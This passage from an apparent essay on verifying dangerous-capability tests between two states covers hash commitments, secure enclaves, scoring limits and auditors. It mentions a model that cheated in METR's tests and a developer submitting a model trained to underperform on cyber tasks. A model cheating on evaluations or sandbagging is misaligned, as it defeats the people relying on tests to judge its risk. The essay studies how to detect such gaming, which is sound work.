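5. On 1 June, State A shows $r$ and $T$ to the auditor, who recalculates the hash and compares it with the one from March.

If the two match, State A did not change the tests or the scoring rules after 1 March. To cheat, it would have had to prepare two different files with the same hash, which would take about $2^{128}$ attempts with SHA-256, far more than any existing computer could make. The check in step 3 matters as much as the auditor's, because without it State A could run one set of tests in the enclave and show the auditor another.

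The small output also protects State B. A dishonest tester could write scoring code that hid information about the model in the score. But the total from 1,000 runs has only 1,001 possible values, so it can carry less than 10 bits of information, while a frontier model contains trillions. State A could still learn the answer to a simple question about the model, so State B should limit the number of tests.

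Releasing so little makes the score harder to interpret. Its standard error could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on how much repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The enclave could calculate the standard error from the results for each task and release it with the score, with almost no loss of secrecy.

#### What a matching hash leaves open

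A matching hash does not show that the tests were good, because State A could have preserved 200 broken tasks. The auditor will already have the file open, so the two states should also ask the auditor to check the tasks, preferably before the test.

The score also doesn't show whether the model cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. The enclave could save an encrypted log that the auditor can open only with keys from both states. Keeping a log would be riskier for both states than deleting everything, but the auditor could check it for cheating.

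The exchange also cannot prove that State B deploys the model it submitted. B could submit a weaker version, or one trained to do badly at hacking. Keeping the questions secret stops B from preparing the model for particular tasks, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, but B could still train it to fail at cyber tasks in general.

State B could reduce the first problem by publishing a hash of the model's weights, which the enclave would check and include in its statement. An inspector could later compare that hash with the files on the servers that customers use. Each update to the weights would change the hash and require another check, and the hash would not cover the product's filters and instructions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes special chips that could confirm that a test ran on the relevant model and that a developer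 had repeated it at regular intervals during training. These chips would have to be installed in the developer's data centres as well as in the test environment.

Choosing the auditor may be the hardest part to negotiate. State B will want someone independent of State A, but A will not send classified hacking techniques to a foreign institute. They could adapt the IAEA's rule and let an auditor from a third country read the file on A's premises, recalculate the hash on a computer that both sides have checked, and leave with only a yes or no.
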